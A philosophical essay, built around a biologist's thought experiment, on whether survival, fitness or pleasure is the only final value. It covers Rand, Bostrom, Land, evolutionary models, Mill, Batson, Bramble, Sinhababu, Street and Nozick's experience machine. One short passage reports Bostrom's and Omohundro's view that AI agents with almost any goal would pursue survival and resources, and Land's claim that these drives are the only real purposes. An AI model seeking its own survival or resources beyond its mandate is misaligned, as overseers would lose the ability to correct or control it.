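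This objection seems right, and it leaves Rand's defenders with a choice about what "life" means. If it means staying alive, the contrast between organisms and the robot has some force, but the argument leads towards the vault. If it means flourishing, the ultimate value can include research and friendship, and the biologist can refuse all three offers, but the argument about what organisms can lose then gives little support to the conclusion. Rand's readers have divided on this point. According to *A Philosophy for Living On Earth*, David Kelley argued for survival as the standard, while others preferred flourishing. Den Uyl and Rasmussen (1983), in *In Defense of Natural End Ethics*, still presented their view as an interpretation and defence of Rand. By 2024, in *More Different Than You Think*, they were arguing against a critic who thought their ethics was close to hers.

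### Useful for almost any aim

Nozick also asked why someone couldn't value death the way Rand values life and try to bring about as much of it as possible. Forrester replies that death is easy to achieve. Elliot Temple, whom he quotes, points out that this is true only of one's own death. Someone who wanted to end all life in the universe would need space travel, wealth and peace at home, and would have to stay alive to use them. Temple thinks that for the first million years, this person would act almost exactly like someone who wanted to spread life.

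Temple means this as a defence of Rand's values. But if people with opposite final aims would protect their lives in much the same way, protecting one's life doesn't show that life is one's final aim.

We can estimate how useful survival is for a particular aim. Suppose the biologist has a 60% chance of solving the salamander problem if she lives, and her colleagues have a 10% chance if she dies. Her survival then adds 50 percentage points, so a precaution that makes her 1 percentage point more likely to live makes a solution 0.5 points more likely. Once she has published the solution, her survival adds nothing to that aim. If, before then, she could save her notes only by running into a burning building, putting survival first would work against the aim.

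So her interest in salamanders gives her a reason to stay alive, though that reason varies with her circumstances and can disappear. She may also value her life for its own sake, as most people do, but its usefulness doesn't show that she must.

### Bostrom and Land on intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A chess program that searches many moves ahead, for example, could use the same search to lose as quickly as possible. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent agent need not drop all its aims other than survival or reproduction. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might be unable to hold a very complicated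 goal.

Bostrom combines this thesis with Omohundro's idea of AI drives, so he expects agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources and better reasoning.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which goals a rational agent can have, because his definition of "intelligence" leaves out responsiveness to reasons. Parfit could accept the thesis and still call a highly intelligent planner irrational for not caring about agony on future Tuesdays.

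The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. *Book Review: Xenosystems*, which discusses a collection of his blog posts, describes his "Will-to-Think", a drive to reflect and develop oneself that extends to one's own values. Land regards leaving those values unexamined as deliberate stupidity, and thinks an agent that did so would probably lose in a fight. In his post "Against Orthogonality", he claimed that the drives useful for almost any goal are the only real purposes, and that every final aim nature has produced began as a means and grew beyond its original use.

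If Land's history is correct, curiosity may have begun as a way of finding food and become a desire to know how limbs regrow. That desire is now a final aim, and it isn't a desire for survival, resources or greater intelligence, so his account of how final aims arise provides examples of the aims he denies. To avoid this, he would have to say that a biologist who studies salamanders only wants to become more capable. If so, she should lose interest as soon as another subject would sharpen her mind more. Some scientists might, but many would keep studying the subject they were curious about.

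An agent could want only resources, as a miser does, or only greater intelligence. Such an agent would be an example of orthogonality, because these are among the many final goals a capable agent could have.

Land's argument about winning is stronger. An agent that refuses to think about certain subjects, or spends its resources on salamanders, may lose to one that puts everything into becoming more powerful. But an agent that cares about salamanders can see this too and, like Temple's enemy of life, build up its strength first and turn to salamanders later. If it still loses, that shows it was weaker, but doesn't show that an agent can't have such aims.

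### What selection predicts

Biology offers a more exact argument about winning. Take two types, A and B, that are equally numerous at the start, and let A multiply 2% faster in every generation. After t generations there are 1.02^t members of A for each member of B, so A's share of the population is

1.02^t / (1.02^t + 1).

| Generations | Members of A for each member of B | A's share | B's share |
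|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 200 | 52 | 98% | 2% |

If a human generation lasts 25 years, 100 generations take 2,500 years. Over that time, a difference too small to notice within a lifetime can determine what most people are like. B can still grow in number while its share of the population falls. If it grows by 1% a generation, its numbers rise about 2.7-fold over the same period, even as its share falls to 12%.

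The forecast assumes that children belong to their parents' type. That is a fair assumption for many genes but a risky one for values, because children can leave the culture they grew up in. If 2% of A's children switched to B in each generation and nobody switched back, A's share after 100 generations would be about 24% instead of 88%. (This assumes that B otherwise just replaces itself.)

The calculation also leaves out what the members of A want. They might long for children, or enjoy sex and dislike contraception, or belong to a religion that encourages large families. Selection acts on how many offspring they have, whatever their motive.

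So the argument may tell us who will exist, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. If people who believed that the earth was flat had more children and passed the belief on, most people would eventually believe it, and the earth would still be round. Someone might reply that values, unlike the shape of the earth, aren't facts that people can get wrong. But then it is even harder to see why the biologist should adopt the values of whoever has the most grandchildren. (Some philosophers argue that evolution gives us reason to distrust our beliefs about value, but that would apply to a belief in the value of survival too.)

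### Why evolved agents want food and status

Even if selection strongly favours fitness, it may not favour a desire for fitness. Economists have built models that show why.

Arthur Robson (2001) asked why individuals would evolve utility functions rather than a fixed response to each situation. In his model, individuals choose among gambles whose odds vary from place to place. Natural selection has had a very long time to fit their tastes to how much each kind of outcome adds to the expected number of offspring, and individuals can learn the local odds. The best design is therefore an individual who inherits tastes for outcomes and learns how to get them.

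Suppose a meal of fruit is worth three times as much to a forager's fertility as a meal of roots, and she likes it three times as much. In one valley she finds fruit on 30% of days, and in another she finds roots on 80%. The fruit valley is better, at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 against 0.8. If a drought cuts the fruit to 20% of days, its value falls to 0.6 and she moves to the root valley. She makes both choices without having to think about children. If she wanted only fitness, she would have to work out which foods lead to more grandchildren, and she would die before she could see most of the results.

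In the model, the link between food and offspring stays stable while the odds change. If that link changes, the agent's inherited taste can mislead her, as a taste for sugar misleads people who live near a bakery.

Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) modelled happiness as a measuring device with a lowest and a highest possible reading. The agent can't tell apart two options whose readings are very close. For example, she might notice only differences of at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale is spread evenly over harvests from 0 to 1,000 baskets, 500 and 520 baskets differ by 0.02 and feel the same. If it covers only 450 to 550 baskets, they differ by 0.2 and she can choose the better one. The best design therefore makes happiness very sensitive around the results she can expect, and moves the scale when those expectations change. This would explain why people get used to good fortune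 and why they care how they compare with their neighbours, whose harvests show what was possible that year.

Rayo and Becker's model shows how selection could produce an agent who cares about doing better than her neighbours and has no interest in her genes. The model assumes that the agent pursues happiness, so it can't show that happiness is all people want.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) studied what people want when they deal with one another in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. They let π(x, y) be the material payoff, which stands for fitness, from doing x when the other person does y. They found that selection can favour people who maximise

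(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x),

where κ lies between 0 and 1. The second term asks how well things would go if the other person acted in the same way. Suppose two people who cooperate get 3 each and two who cheat get 1 each, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. A purely self-interested person (κ = 0) always cheats. With κ = ½, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and cheating is worth 2.5. Against a cheat, cooperating is worth 1.5 and cheating is worth 1. So this person cooperates either way, from something like a sense of fair play.

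The value of κ that selection favours depends on how much more often people of the same type meet than they would by chance. If they meet at random, selection favours a κ of 0, which means self-interest. The model's payoffs already stand for fitness, so the model doesn't explain why anyone wants food or friends. But it shows that an agent who cares only about her own fitness can lose out to one who also cares about acting fairly.

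### What contraception shows

The use of contraception is good evidence that people don't ultimately want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. People who use it know what it does and often go to some trouble to get it. A man whose only aim was to have genetic descendants would try to donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but few men do.

Parents who space out births in hard times may be following a strategy for having more descendants, because they can do more for each child. This explanation is much less plausible for people who choose to have no children and do nothing unusual to help their relatives have more. These people also don't seem to be mistaken about how to have more descendants. If someone told them that they would leave fewer genes behind, most would agree and still choose not to have children.

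The models suggest a better explanation. When sex usually led to children, a desire for sex and a readiness to love whatever children came along could lead people to reproduce without much direct desire for children. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, so selection may now favour people who want children more directly, and such people may be common in the distant future. Even they might refuse the clinic, because wanting to bring up a child is different from wanting millions of genetic descendants one will never meet.

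The use of contraception rules out the claim that every agent ultimately seeks reproduction, though it doesn't show that choosing not to reproduce is rational. Anyone who thinks that reproduction must come first therefore has to say that a great many people are choosing badly.

### Hanson on maladaptive values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern culture is going badly wrong. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out the reasoning from a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson argues that competition between cultures, like competition between species, matters more for adaptation than change within them. Over the last couple of centuries, a few large cultures have replaced many separate ones, so most change now happens within cultures. War and famine are also rarer, so harmful norms are less likely to destroy the societies that adopt them. As a result, values can drift a long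 way before anything corrects them.

Low fertility is Hanson's clearest example. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, one mechanism he proposes is that people imitate those with high status, and education has become one of the most powerful signs of status. He thinks this makes education a poor guide to choosing a partner for anyone who wants the population to grow.

Hanson's worry is a serious one for the many people who value science or open debate and assume that these things will last. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, a population would fall to about 6% of its original size in ten generations. Groups with high fertility, such as the Amish, would make up a growing share of those who remained, provided that enough of their children stayed in the group.

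However, "maladaptive" in Hanson's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) means bad for a culture's chances of lasting. A norm that forced girls to marry at fifteen might be highly adaptive, but it would still be terrible. Hanson also says that reason is not the main cause of today's rapid changes in norms. That should make people less confident that their new values are an improvement. But reason didn't produce most of the old norms either, and the fact that they lasted doesn't show that they were good.

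The biologist could accept nearly everything Hanson says about the danger. She wants people to keep studying salamanders after her death, which won't happen if the societies that pay for such work die out. That gives her a reason to train students, support parents who want more children, and perhaps have children herself. But it doesn't give her a reason to choose the clinic, which would end her own research and produce descendants who might have no interest in salamanders.

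## Arguments that only pleasure is worth valuing

Natural selection may explain why people like food, sex and company, but a hedonist can give the simpler reason that they all feel good. This could mean that people want these things only for the pleasure they bring, or that only the pleasure makes them worth wanting. The first claim is about motivation and the second is about value. John Stuart Mill tried to infer the second from the first.

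### Does everyone want only pleasure?

The French moralist La Rochefoucauld thought that even the most disinterested love is "a kind of bargain" from which the lover hopes to gain. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) treats this as the orthodox view in Western thought. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) says that psychologists long assumed something similar, that people help others because helping ultimately benefits themselves. Psychological hedonism is the narrower claim that the benefit everyone ultimately seeks is pleasure or relief from pain.

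Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, objected in his sermons of 1726 that many pleasures depend on a desire for something other than pleasure. If the biologist didn't care how limbs regrow, finding out wouldn't delight her. Her pleasure comes from getting something she already wanted.

The order of events doesn't prove as much as Butler hoped. A thirsty man wants water before he feels the relief of drinking it, yet he may want the water only for the relief. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of lilac, need no earlier desire. Butler's point is more convincing if we ask what each person would accept as a substitute. The man might be just as satisfied with a pill that safely removed his thirst. A pill that removed the biologist's curiosity would end any discomfort she feels at not knowing, but it wouldn't give her what she wanted. Even if the pill added the joy of discovery, some people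 would turn it down, as Yudkowsky said he would. A hedonist can reply that these people refuse the pill to escape the discomfort they feel at the thought of it. But a hedonist could say this about almost any choice, so the reply needs independent evidence.

Matthew Silverstein (*In Defense of Happiness*, 2000) accepts that people want things other than happiness, but argues that happiness has shaped those desires, because people come to want what tends to make them happy. Even if this is true of every desire, it doesn't support psychological hedonism. A child might work at mathematics for her teacher's praise, come to love mathematics, and as an adult keep working on a problem that makes her miserable. Silverstein's claim matters more to the debate about value, where he uses it to explain why people care so much about reality even if reality isn't good in itself.

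### Helping when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson tested the egoist's view of helping by giving people an easy way to escape the situation. In the first of two experiments in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), he and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks. Each student could offer to take the remaining shocks in her place.

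The experimenters raised or lowered each student's empathy by leading her to think that Elaine's values and interests were either much like her own or very different. They also told some students that if they didn't help, they would see only the first two rounds of shocks, and told the others that they would have to watch them all. If empathy makes people help only to end their own distress, students with strong empathy should help less when they can stop watching.

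| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% offered to help | 64% offered to help |
| High empathy | 91% offered to help | 82% offered to help |

Being able to leave easily greatly reduced helping when empathy was low, but not when it was high. Each of the four groups had only 11 students, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one student. However, In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, and that they consistently suggest people with little empathy help for egoistic reasons.

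Elliott Sober and David Wilson doubt that such experiments can settle the matter. A student who leaves the room no longer sees Elaine's pain but still remembers it. A student with strong empathy might expect to feel bad for the rest of the day, and might help Elaine in order to avoid that. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this idea in 2009 by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. Those with strong empathy still tended to help.

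Egoists can suggest other rewards, and experimenters can test them one at a time. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) say that Batson and others have found evidence against several of these, including escaping social disapproval, guilt and shame. Their rival explanation is that empathy makes people feel partly at one with the victim, so they also help themselves when they help her. Even if this is right, wanting what is good for a larger self isn't the same as wanting pleasure.

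Real concern for others now explains the results better than the particular rewards that experimenters have tested, though Sober and Wilson are right that an egoist can always suggest another reward. One case of such concern is enough to refute egoism, which is a claim about everyone. But it doesn't refute hedonism about value, because the helpers wanted Elaine's pain to stop and so may still have cared only about pleasure and pain, though not only their own.

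### Mill's proof

Mill's argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861) runs roughly as follows. By "happiness" he means pleasure and the absence of pain.

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Everyone desires her own happiness, so happiness is desirable.
3. People desire other things only as means to happiness or as parts of it.
4. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

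Mill argues that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only proof that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected that "visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. Mill's defenders answer that he is describing evidence for what is desirable, not defining the word. What people want for its own sake, once they know it well, may be the best available evidence of what is worth wanting. But then the biologist's desire for knowledge is also evidence that knowledge is worth wanting, unless the third premise rules it out.

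Mill accepts that people want virtue, music or money for their own sake. A miser first wants money for what it will buy and later wants simply to have it. Mill says that money has then become part of the miser's happiness. If Mill means money itself, happiness includes things other than pleasure, and the biologist's happiness could include real discoveries. If he means only the pleasure of having money, the miser doesn't want money for its own sake after all.

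Mill defends the view that only pleasure is worth valuing by claiming that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same. But someone who leaves money to fight malaria may enjoy the thought of a world without it, and yet he wants malaria to end, which will happen only after he is dead. If he had wanted only the pleasant thought, he could have got it by deceiving himself, without leaving any money.

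### Benefits that nobody feels

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) thinks that the best reason to be a hedonist is the "experience requirement", which says that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experiences are like. Not everyone finds this obvious, so he argues for it and then derives hedonism from it, without relying on claims about what people want.

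1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after her death.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm her without affecting her experiences.
4. The likely reason is that benefits and harms are nothing more than changes in experience.
5. If so, they are probably nothing more than changes in pleasure and pain.

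To support the second premise, Bramble points to Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and others who devoted their lives to work that hardly anyone appreciated until they were dead. He argues that if fame after death could benefit them, their enormous fame would make their lives not so unfortunate, but we still think they were. He admits that this isn't decisive, because fame after death might be only a slight benefit, though he can't see why it would always be slight. But even a large benefit can fail to make up for decades of loneliness and despair, and someone might think that van Gogh's life would have been even sadder if all his paintings had burned.

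The first premise is also open to doubt. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is alive, if what benefits her needn't affect her experience. It matters for goods such as knowing how limbs regrow and being a friend, because these are things a person does or ways she is, and the dead no longer do or are anything. Suppose the biologist believes a theory for the rest of her life. Whether it is true may make no difference to how her life feels, but she knows how limbs regrow only if it is true, and she has to be alive to know it. A person who counts such knowledge as a benefit can therefore reject the experience requirement without accepting benefits after death.

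One might try to satisfy the requirement with a mixed good, such as pleasure combined with real fame. Bramble replies that a woman could lose her fame without learning of it and feel just as pleased. The loss would harm her on the mixed view, even though her experience has not changed.

He takes his last step for granted, though it is less secure. Kraut, who rejected the oyster's life, agrees that everything good for a person lies in her experience, but someone can hold that view without thinking that only pleasantness counts. Understanding a proof and lying in the sun might be equally pleasant, yet understanding the proof might be the better experience.

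### Looking inward

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), Neil Sinhababu argues from the limits of what people can know. He first argues for doubting all moral beliefs, then makes an exception for one.

1. When people disagree about morality, at least one side is wrong.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, we should keep only beliefs that come from a reliable process.
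4. Looking inward at one's own experience is reliable, and it reveals that pleasure is good.
5. No other process for forming basic moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So the only moral beliefs we should keep are that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that.

Sinhababu takes his example of disagreement from the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem is full of revenge, but nobody in it thinks these deaths worth avenging, and they are a minor part of its happy ending. We are sure that the Greeks were badly wrong. Sinhababu argues that because there are so many cases like this, each of us should suspect that our own moral beliefs contain mistakes too, just as each of us should expect to have an appendix because other people have one.

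Sinhababu thinks introspection escapes this doubt. Someone who looks at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, and he thinks someone who enjoys a meal can notice in the same way that her pleasure is good. When he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something pleasant and the doubt goes away. He attributes the belief that sexual pleasure is bad to disgust or guilt, not to attending to the pleasure, so he doesn't count it as evidence against his view.

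Hedonists disagree about how far to trust introspection. Many philosophers think that pleasures have no common feel, since sunbathing and drinking a cold beer seem so different. Bramble replies that people are poor judges of their own experience. He cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely denies being angry while he washes the dishes, though his wife can see that he is. He also cites people who realize how unpleasant a refrigerator's whine was only when it stops. Such mistakes help explain why people might miss a common feel, but they also make introspection look like a weak foundation for ethics. Sinhababu can answer that even Schwitzgebel accepts that people can tell when they are in serious pain.

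The claim that introspection can reveal value is more doubtful. Everyone agrees that pleasure feels good, but the claim that a pleasant state is worth bringing about, for strangers as well as for oneself, goes further. Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, argues that the appeal to direct access fails on either of two views of value. If goodness is something over and above the natural world, it is unclear how anyone could detect it by attending to a feeling. If goodness simply is pleasure, being directly acquainted with pleasure still doesn't show that the two are identical.

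Sinhababu takes the second view and compares it with the discovery that water is H₂O. He accepts that people can know a thing is present without knowing what it is identical to, as they drank water for thousands of years without knowing it was H₂O. So he adds a theory of moral feelings. Hope and delight are pleasant, and he thinks they accurately represent whatever shares their pleasant character, namely pleasure. He outlines this theory but leaves its defence for later. His case for pleasure's goodness therefore depends on a disputed theory as well as on introspection.

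His conclusion is also weaker than the claim that only pleasure is good. By his own account, introspection alone can't tell us about the value of anything outside experience, so it can't show that knowledge or friendship lacks value. He asks us only to doubt that they are good. If the biologist accepted the whole argument, she would have to stop claiming to know that discovery is worth pursuing for its own sake. She could still want to discover things, as people often want to pursue projects they aren't sure are worthwhile.

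### Street's dilemma and the belief that pain is bad

Evolution provides another reason to doubt many beliefs about value. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" challenges realists such as Parfit to explain how that influence relates to the truth about value.

- If there is no relation, our beliefs about value are probably mistaken, because it would take great luck for selection to have pushed us towards the truth.
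- If selection favoured ancestors who saw the truth about value, the realist has to explain how seeing it helped them to reproduce. Street thinks there is a better explanation. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not the children's welfare had any value independent of them.

Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. If value depends on what people care about, there is no independent truth about value that evolution could have led them away from.

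De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to save realism by showing that one principle escapes. It comes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than any other's. Selection would hardly favour people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore credit the principle to reason, which evolved because it is useful in general. But the principle doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. In their book *The point of view of the universe* (2014), they defend the utilitarian view that pleasure is what we should increase. A debunking argument for that view needs something like these premises:

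1. If evolution would have led us to hold a belief about value whether or not it was true, we should give it up unless it has independent support.
2. Evolution would have led us to value survival, children, friends and knowledge whether or not they are good in themselves.
3. The belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad has independent support, because we know from experience what they are like.
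4. So that is the belief about what is good that survives.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues the opposite. If evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad. Street asks us to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Evolution seems least able to explain the view that the good life is that of an ascetic contemplating deep truths or a celibate in communion with God. So someone who consistently rejects beliefs about value that evolution explains might end up with a morality in which suffering isn't bad.

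De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being equally, it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is so great. If they learn that they admire him only because they were brainwashed, they shouldn't just go back to their disagreement, because they have lost their reason to think him great in any way.

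A better reply is that a creature that relished breaking its bones would be feeling pleasure, not pain, and a hedonist can say that it would be right to think that pleasure good. Evolution determines which events hurt, but that doesn't explain away the badness of hurting. Sinhababu adds that introspection evolved to be reliable, because creatures that misjudged their own experiences would form false beliefs about their surroundings. The belief that pleasure is good would then be a by-product of a reliable faculty.

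But this depends on introspection revealing that pain is bad, and not only what it is like. Kahane points out that we can be right about what pain is like even if evolution explains why we believe it is bad. If the hedonist says instead that pain is obviously bad on reflection, other people can say the same about their own convictions. Many parents, after reflecting as much as they can, still think they have special reasons to care for their children, and the biologist may still think that knowledge is worth having.

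Some realists instead answer Street that if pain really is bad, evolution happened to push us towards a true belief by making us hate it. They assume that pain is bad in order to defend the belief that it is, but we may likewise be unable to defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on some of what we see. But if realists may assume that pain is bad, others may assume that knowledge is good and say that evolution pushed us towards that truth by making us curious. Debunking arguments therefore help hedonists only if pleasure has support that other goods lack, and the best candidate is still the disputed appeal to introspection.

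### Engineered bliss

If pleasure matters as much as hedonists think, it matters that most lives contain far less of it than they could. The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), proposed using genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He wants people to live on "gradients" of bliss rather than in constant, uniform ecstasy, so that some things still feel better than others but even the worst moments feel good.

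Suppose the biologist's mood falls to −5 when an experiment fails and rises to 5 when one succeeds. If Pearce's technology added 10 to every mood, failure would feel like 5 and success like 15. She would still feel ten points better when an experiment succeeded, so her feelings could still guide her research. If a device held her mood at 15, success and failure would feel the same.

*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay defending lasting artificial happiness, describes how cruder methods go wrong. The effects of many drugs weaken with repeated use, and stopping brings on the opposite mood. Stimulants reinforce whatever a person is doing, so some users repeat one task for tens of hours. They can also make the present seem so important that people stop caring about their future selves. The essay recommends combining psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods.

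Some hedonists have their own reason to reject constant bliss. Bramble holds that a pleasure that merely repeats earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, though it may refresh a person for new pleasures. On this view, a tenth year of unvarying bliss would add nothing to the first nine. This is hard to believe of smaller pleasures, such as a good cup of coffee every morning. Bramble answers that many of these vary more than we notice, and that the rest are useful but not good in themselves.

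The biologist could accept Pearce's offer without becoming a hedonist, since she would keep her laboratory and her friends and enjoy them more. She might still hesitate, because if a close friend died, her mood might fall only from 15 to 5, and she may think friendship calls for grief. A hedonist will say that a milder happiness can mark the loss just as well and that nothing about the pain is good. Someone who wants her feelings to fit what has happened will think a person who feels fairly cheerful at a friend's funeral is missing something.

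### Giving up one's own good

Suppose Bramble is right about well-being, and the biologist knows this and believes the machine would give her the best life she could have. She might still refuse for the sake of the salamander problem. Hedonism about well-being is a theory of what her own good consists in, and it does not settle how much weight she should give that good. To call her irrational, a hedonist also needs the kind of premise Parfit rejected, that she must put her own well-being first.

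Many hedonists would reject the premise too. A utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure equally, so if the biologist's research would spare thousands of patients severe pain, a hedonistic utilitarian would tell her to stay out of the machine even if her own life would be much worse. An egoist with the same view of well-being would tell her to go in.

Roger Crisp once defended a view close to Sidgwick's, on which a rational person has reason to pursue both self-interest and impartial benevolence. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) is less sure about self-interest. He imagines one distant planet where rational beings give up something of value for no reason, and another where they are entirely unselfish and will sacrifice their own good for others. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful.

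The biologist's case is harder to judge if her discovery would never give anyone any pleasure. If only pleasure has value of any kind, she is like the people on the first planet, who throw value away. But hedonism about well-being is a weaker claim. It implies that the discovery wouldn't in itself make anyone's life go better. It leaves open whether understanding how limbs regrow is worth having even if it benefits nobody. If it is, she has a reason to give up some of her own good for it.

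## Thought experiments for goods other than pleasure

Philosophers test whether anything besides pleasure is worth having by imagining a life or a world that has plenty of pleasure but lacks something else. If that life or world seems to fall short, the missing thing may be good in itself. Plato used this method in the fourth century BC.

### Plato's mollusc and Ross's worlds

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks a young man, Protarchus, whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing more. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, judgement or reasoning. Protarchus could not remember past pleasures, realise that he was enjoying himself, or work out how to enjoy himself later. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer. Socrates also describes the opposite, a life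 of complete understanding without any pleasure or pain. Protarchus doesn't want that either, and they agree that a life combining pleasure and understanding is better than both.

A hedonist can object that Socrates has removed many pleasures along with the mind. People enjoy remembering a holiday and looking forward to dinner, and a mollusc can do neither. Socrates did promise the greatest pleasures, but that is hard to keep in mind while imagining a mollusc. Someone could also agree with Socrates and still think that only experience matters. Kraut, who holds that view, imagines a music lover excited about hearing a new orchestra. She would be deeply disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the sound, because pleasure is only one part of the rich experience she wants.

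The philosopher W. D. Ross tried to hold pleasure fixed in *The Right and the Good* (1930) by imagining two universes with equal amounts of it, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. He thought the virtuous universe was clearly better. He then imagined two universes with the same amount of pleasure, the same amount of virtue, and the same share of pleasure going to the virtuous, but in one of them people understood the laws of nature far better. He thought that universe was better than the other. He concluded that virtue and knowledge, like pleasure, are good in themselves.

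Ross was asking what makes a universe better, which may differ from what makes anyone's life better. If he is right, the biologist has a reason to find out how limbs regrow even if knowing doesn't benefit her. But understanding usually leads to better medicine and other benefits, and readers may count these when comparing the two universes, even though Ross rules them out. A hedonist may also judge the universes equally good, and Ross offers no argument against this beyond the comparison itself.

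### Nozick's two versions

Nozick's experience machine leaves a person's inner life intact and removes only the world outside it. In the 1974 version, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Every two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences.

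In the 1989 version, you enter for life. A library of suggestions, taken from biographies and improved by novelists and psychologists, helps anyone with a poor imagination, and a random setting can provide surprises. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines. As in the 1974 version, everyone else can have one too, so you don't need to stay outside to help other people.

The longer stay removes a reason for refusing that a hedonist can accept as a good one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could refuse the 1974 offer because coming out every two years would be depressing. Nozick's question also becomes clearer. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, observes that the 1974 passage never mentions well-being or value, only what "matters to us", which could just mean what people care about. In 1989 Nozick writes about the best life. He argues that if all that counted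 was how a life feels from the inside, nothing could be better than plugging in.

### Three reasons and two more machines

Nozick gave three reasons in 1974 for staying out.

- People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person, and he calls someone floating in a tank an "indeterminate blob".
- The machine limits them to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

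Hedonists can challenge each of these. Geist (2024), in *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, borrows a reply to the first from Roger Crisp. The reply is that people seldom get much pleasure by aiming directly at it, which may be why they have come to want to do things instead. But this explains only the origin of the desire, which is still a desire to do things.

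A hedonist can reply to the second reason with Bramble's suggestion that the machine could improve the options its users seem to have and let them choose. Suppose the biologist sits up all night in the machine with a friend who seems to be dying. The friend doesn't exist, but the biologist has still chosen kindness over sleep, so she has a character and isn't a blob, though her character never does anyone any good.

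Kraut replies to the third reason that the machine could give the biologist the full text of real books, so she could learn physics and history and would have access to the outside world after all. He adds that we admire people who devote themselves to music or novels. Someone who hears Bach's solo violin sonatas in the machine hears exactly what she would hear in a concert hall, and Kraut thinks she loses nothing by being wrong about where the sound comes from. He seems right about Bach, but friendship is a harder case for him. A reader of *Madame Bovary* knows that its heroine never lived, whereas the biologist in the machine would falsely believe that her friends were fond of her.

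Nozick tested his reasons by imagining other machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, as long as you remained yourself. If the experience machine's only flaw was that it left you a blob, you could use the transformation machine first and then plug in, but Nozick was sure that nobody would. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced.

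With all three machines, the biologist could become more patient and brilliant, have the result machine deliver the solution to the salamander problem, and spend her life enjoying the experience of solving it. She would lack only the achievement of having solved it herself. Nozick suggested that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

These extra machines help identify what is missing, but they make it harder to predict who would refuse. A scientist who mainly wants patients to grow new limbs might use all three, since the result machine is more reliable than she is. Only someone who wants to make the discovery herself still has a reason to decline.

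### From a refusal to a value

Some philosophers have read Nozick's argument as a deduction from what people prefer.

1. Most reasonable people value contact with reality for its own sake.
2. Whatever most reasonable people value for its own sake makes a life better.
3. So contact with reality makes a life better, and hedonism about well-being is false.

The second premise is the weak one. In some societies most people have valued family honour for its own sake, sometimes enough to kill for it, but it doesn't follow that family honour makes anyone's life better. The premise also comes close to assuming that people benefit from getting what they want, which a hedonist denies. Nozick rejected this reading and thought that reality matters whether or not we desire it.

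A better version argues from a judgement to its best explanation.

1. People who think carefully about the machine judge that plugging in would not be the best life for someone.
2. The best explanation of this judgement is that contact with reality makes a life better.
3. So contact with reality probably does make a life better.

This version starts from a judgement about what is good for a person rather than from a choice. Bramble thinks Nozick asks what you would choose only to prompt that judgement. The difference matters because many people would refuse to plug in out of a reasonable fear that the machine might break down or that fanatics might storm the building. We can avoid this problem by asking about someone whose machine, as it happens, never fails. Bramble says most people still don't think she has the best life.

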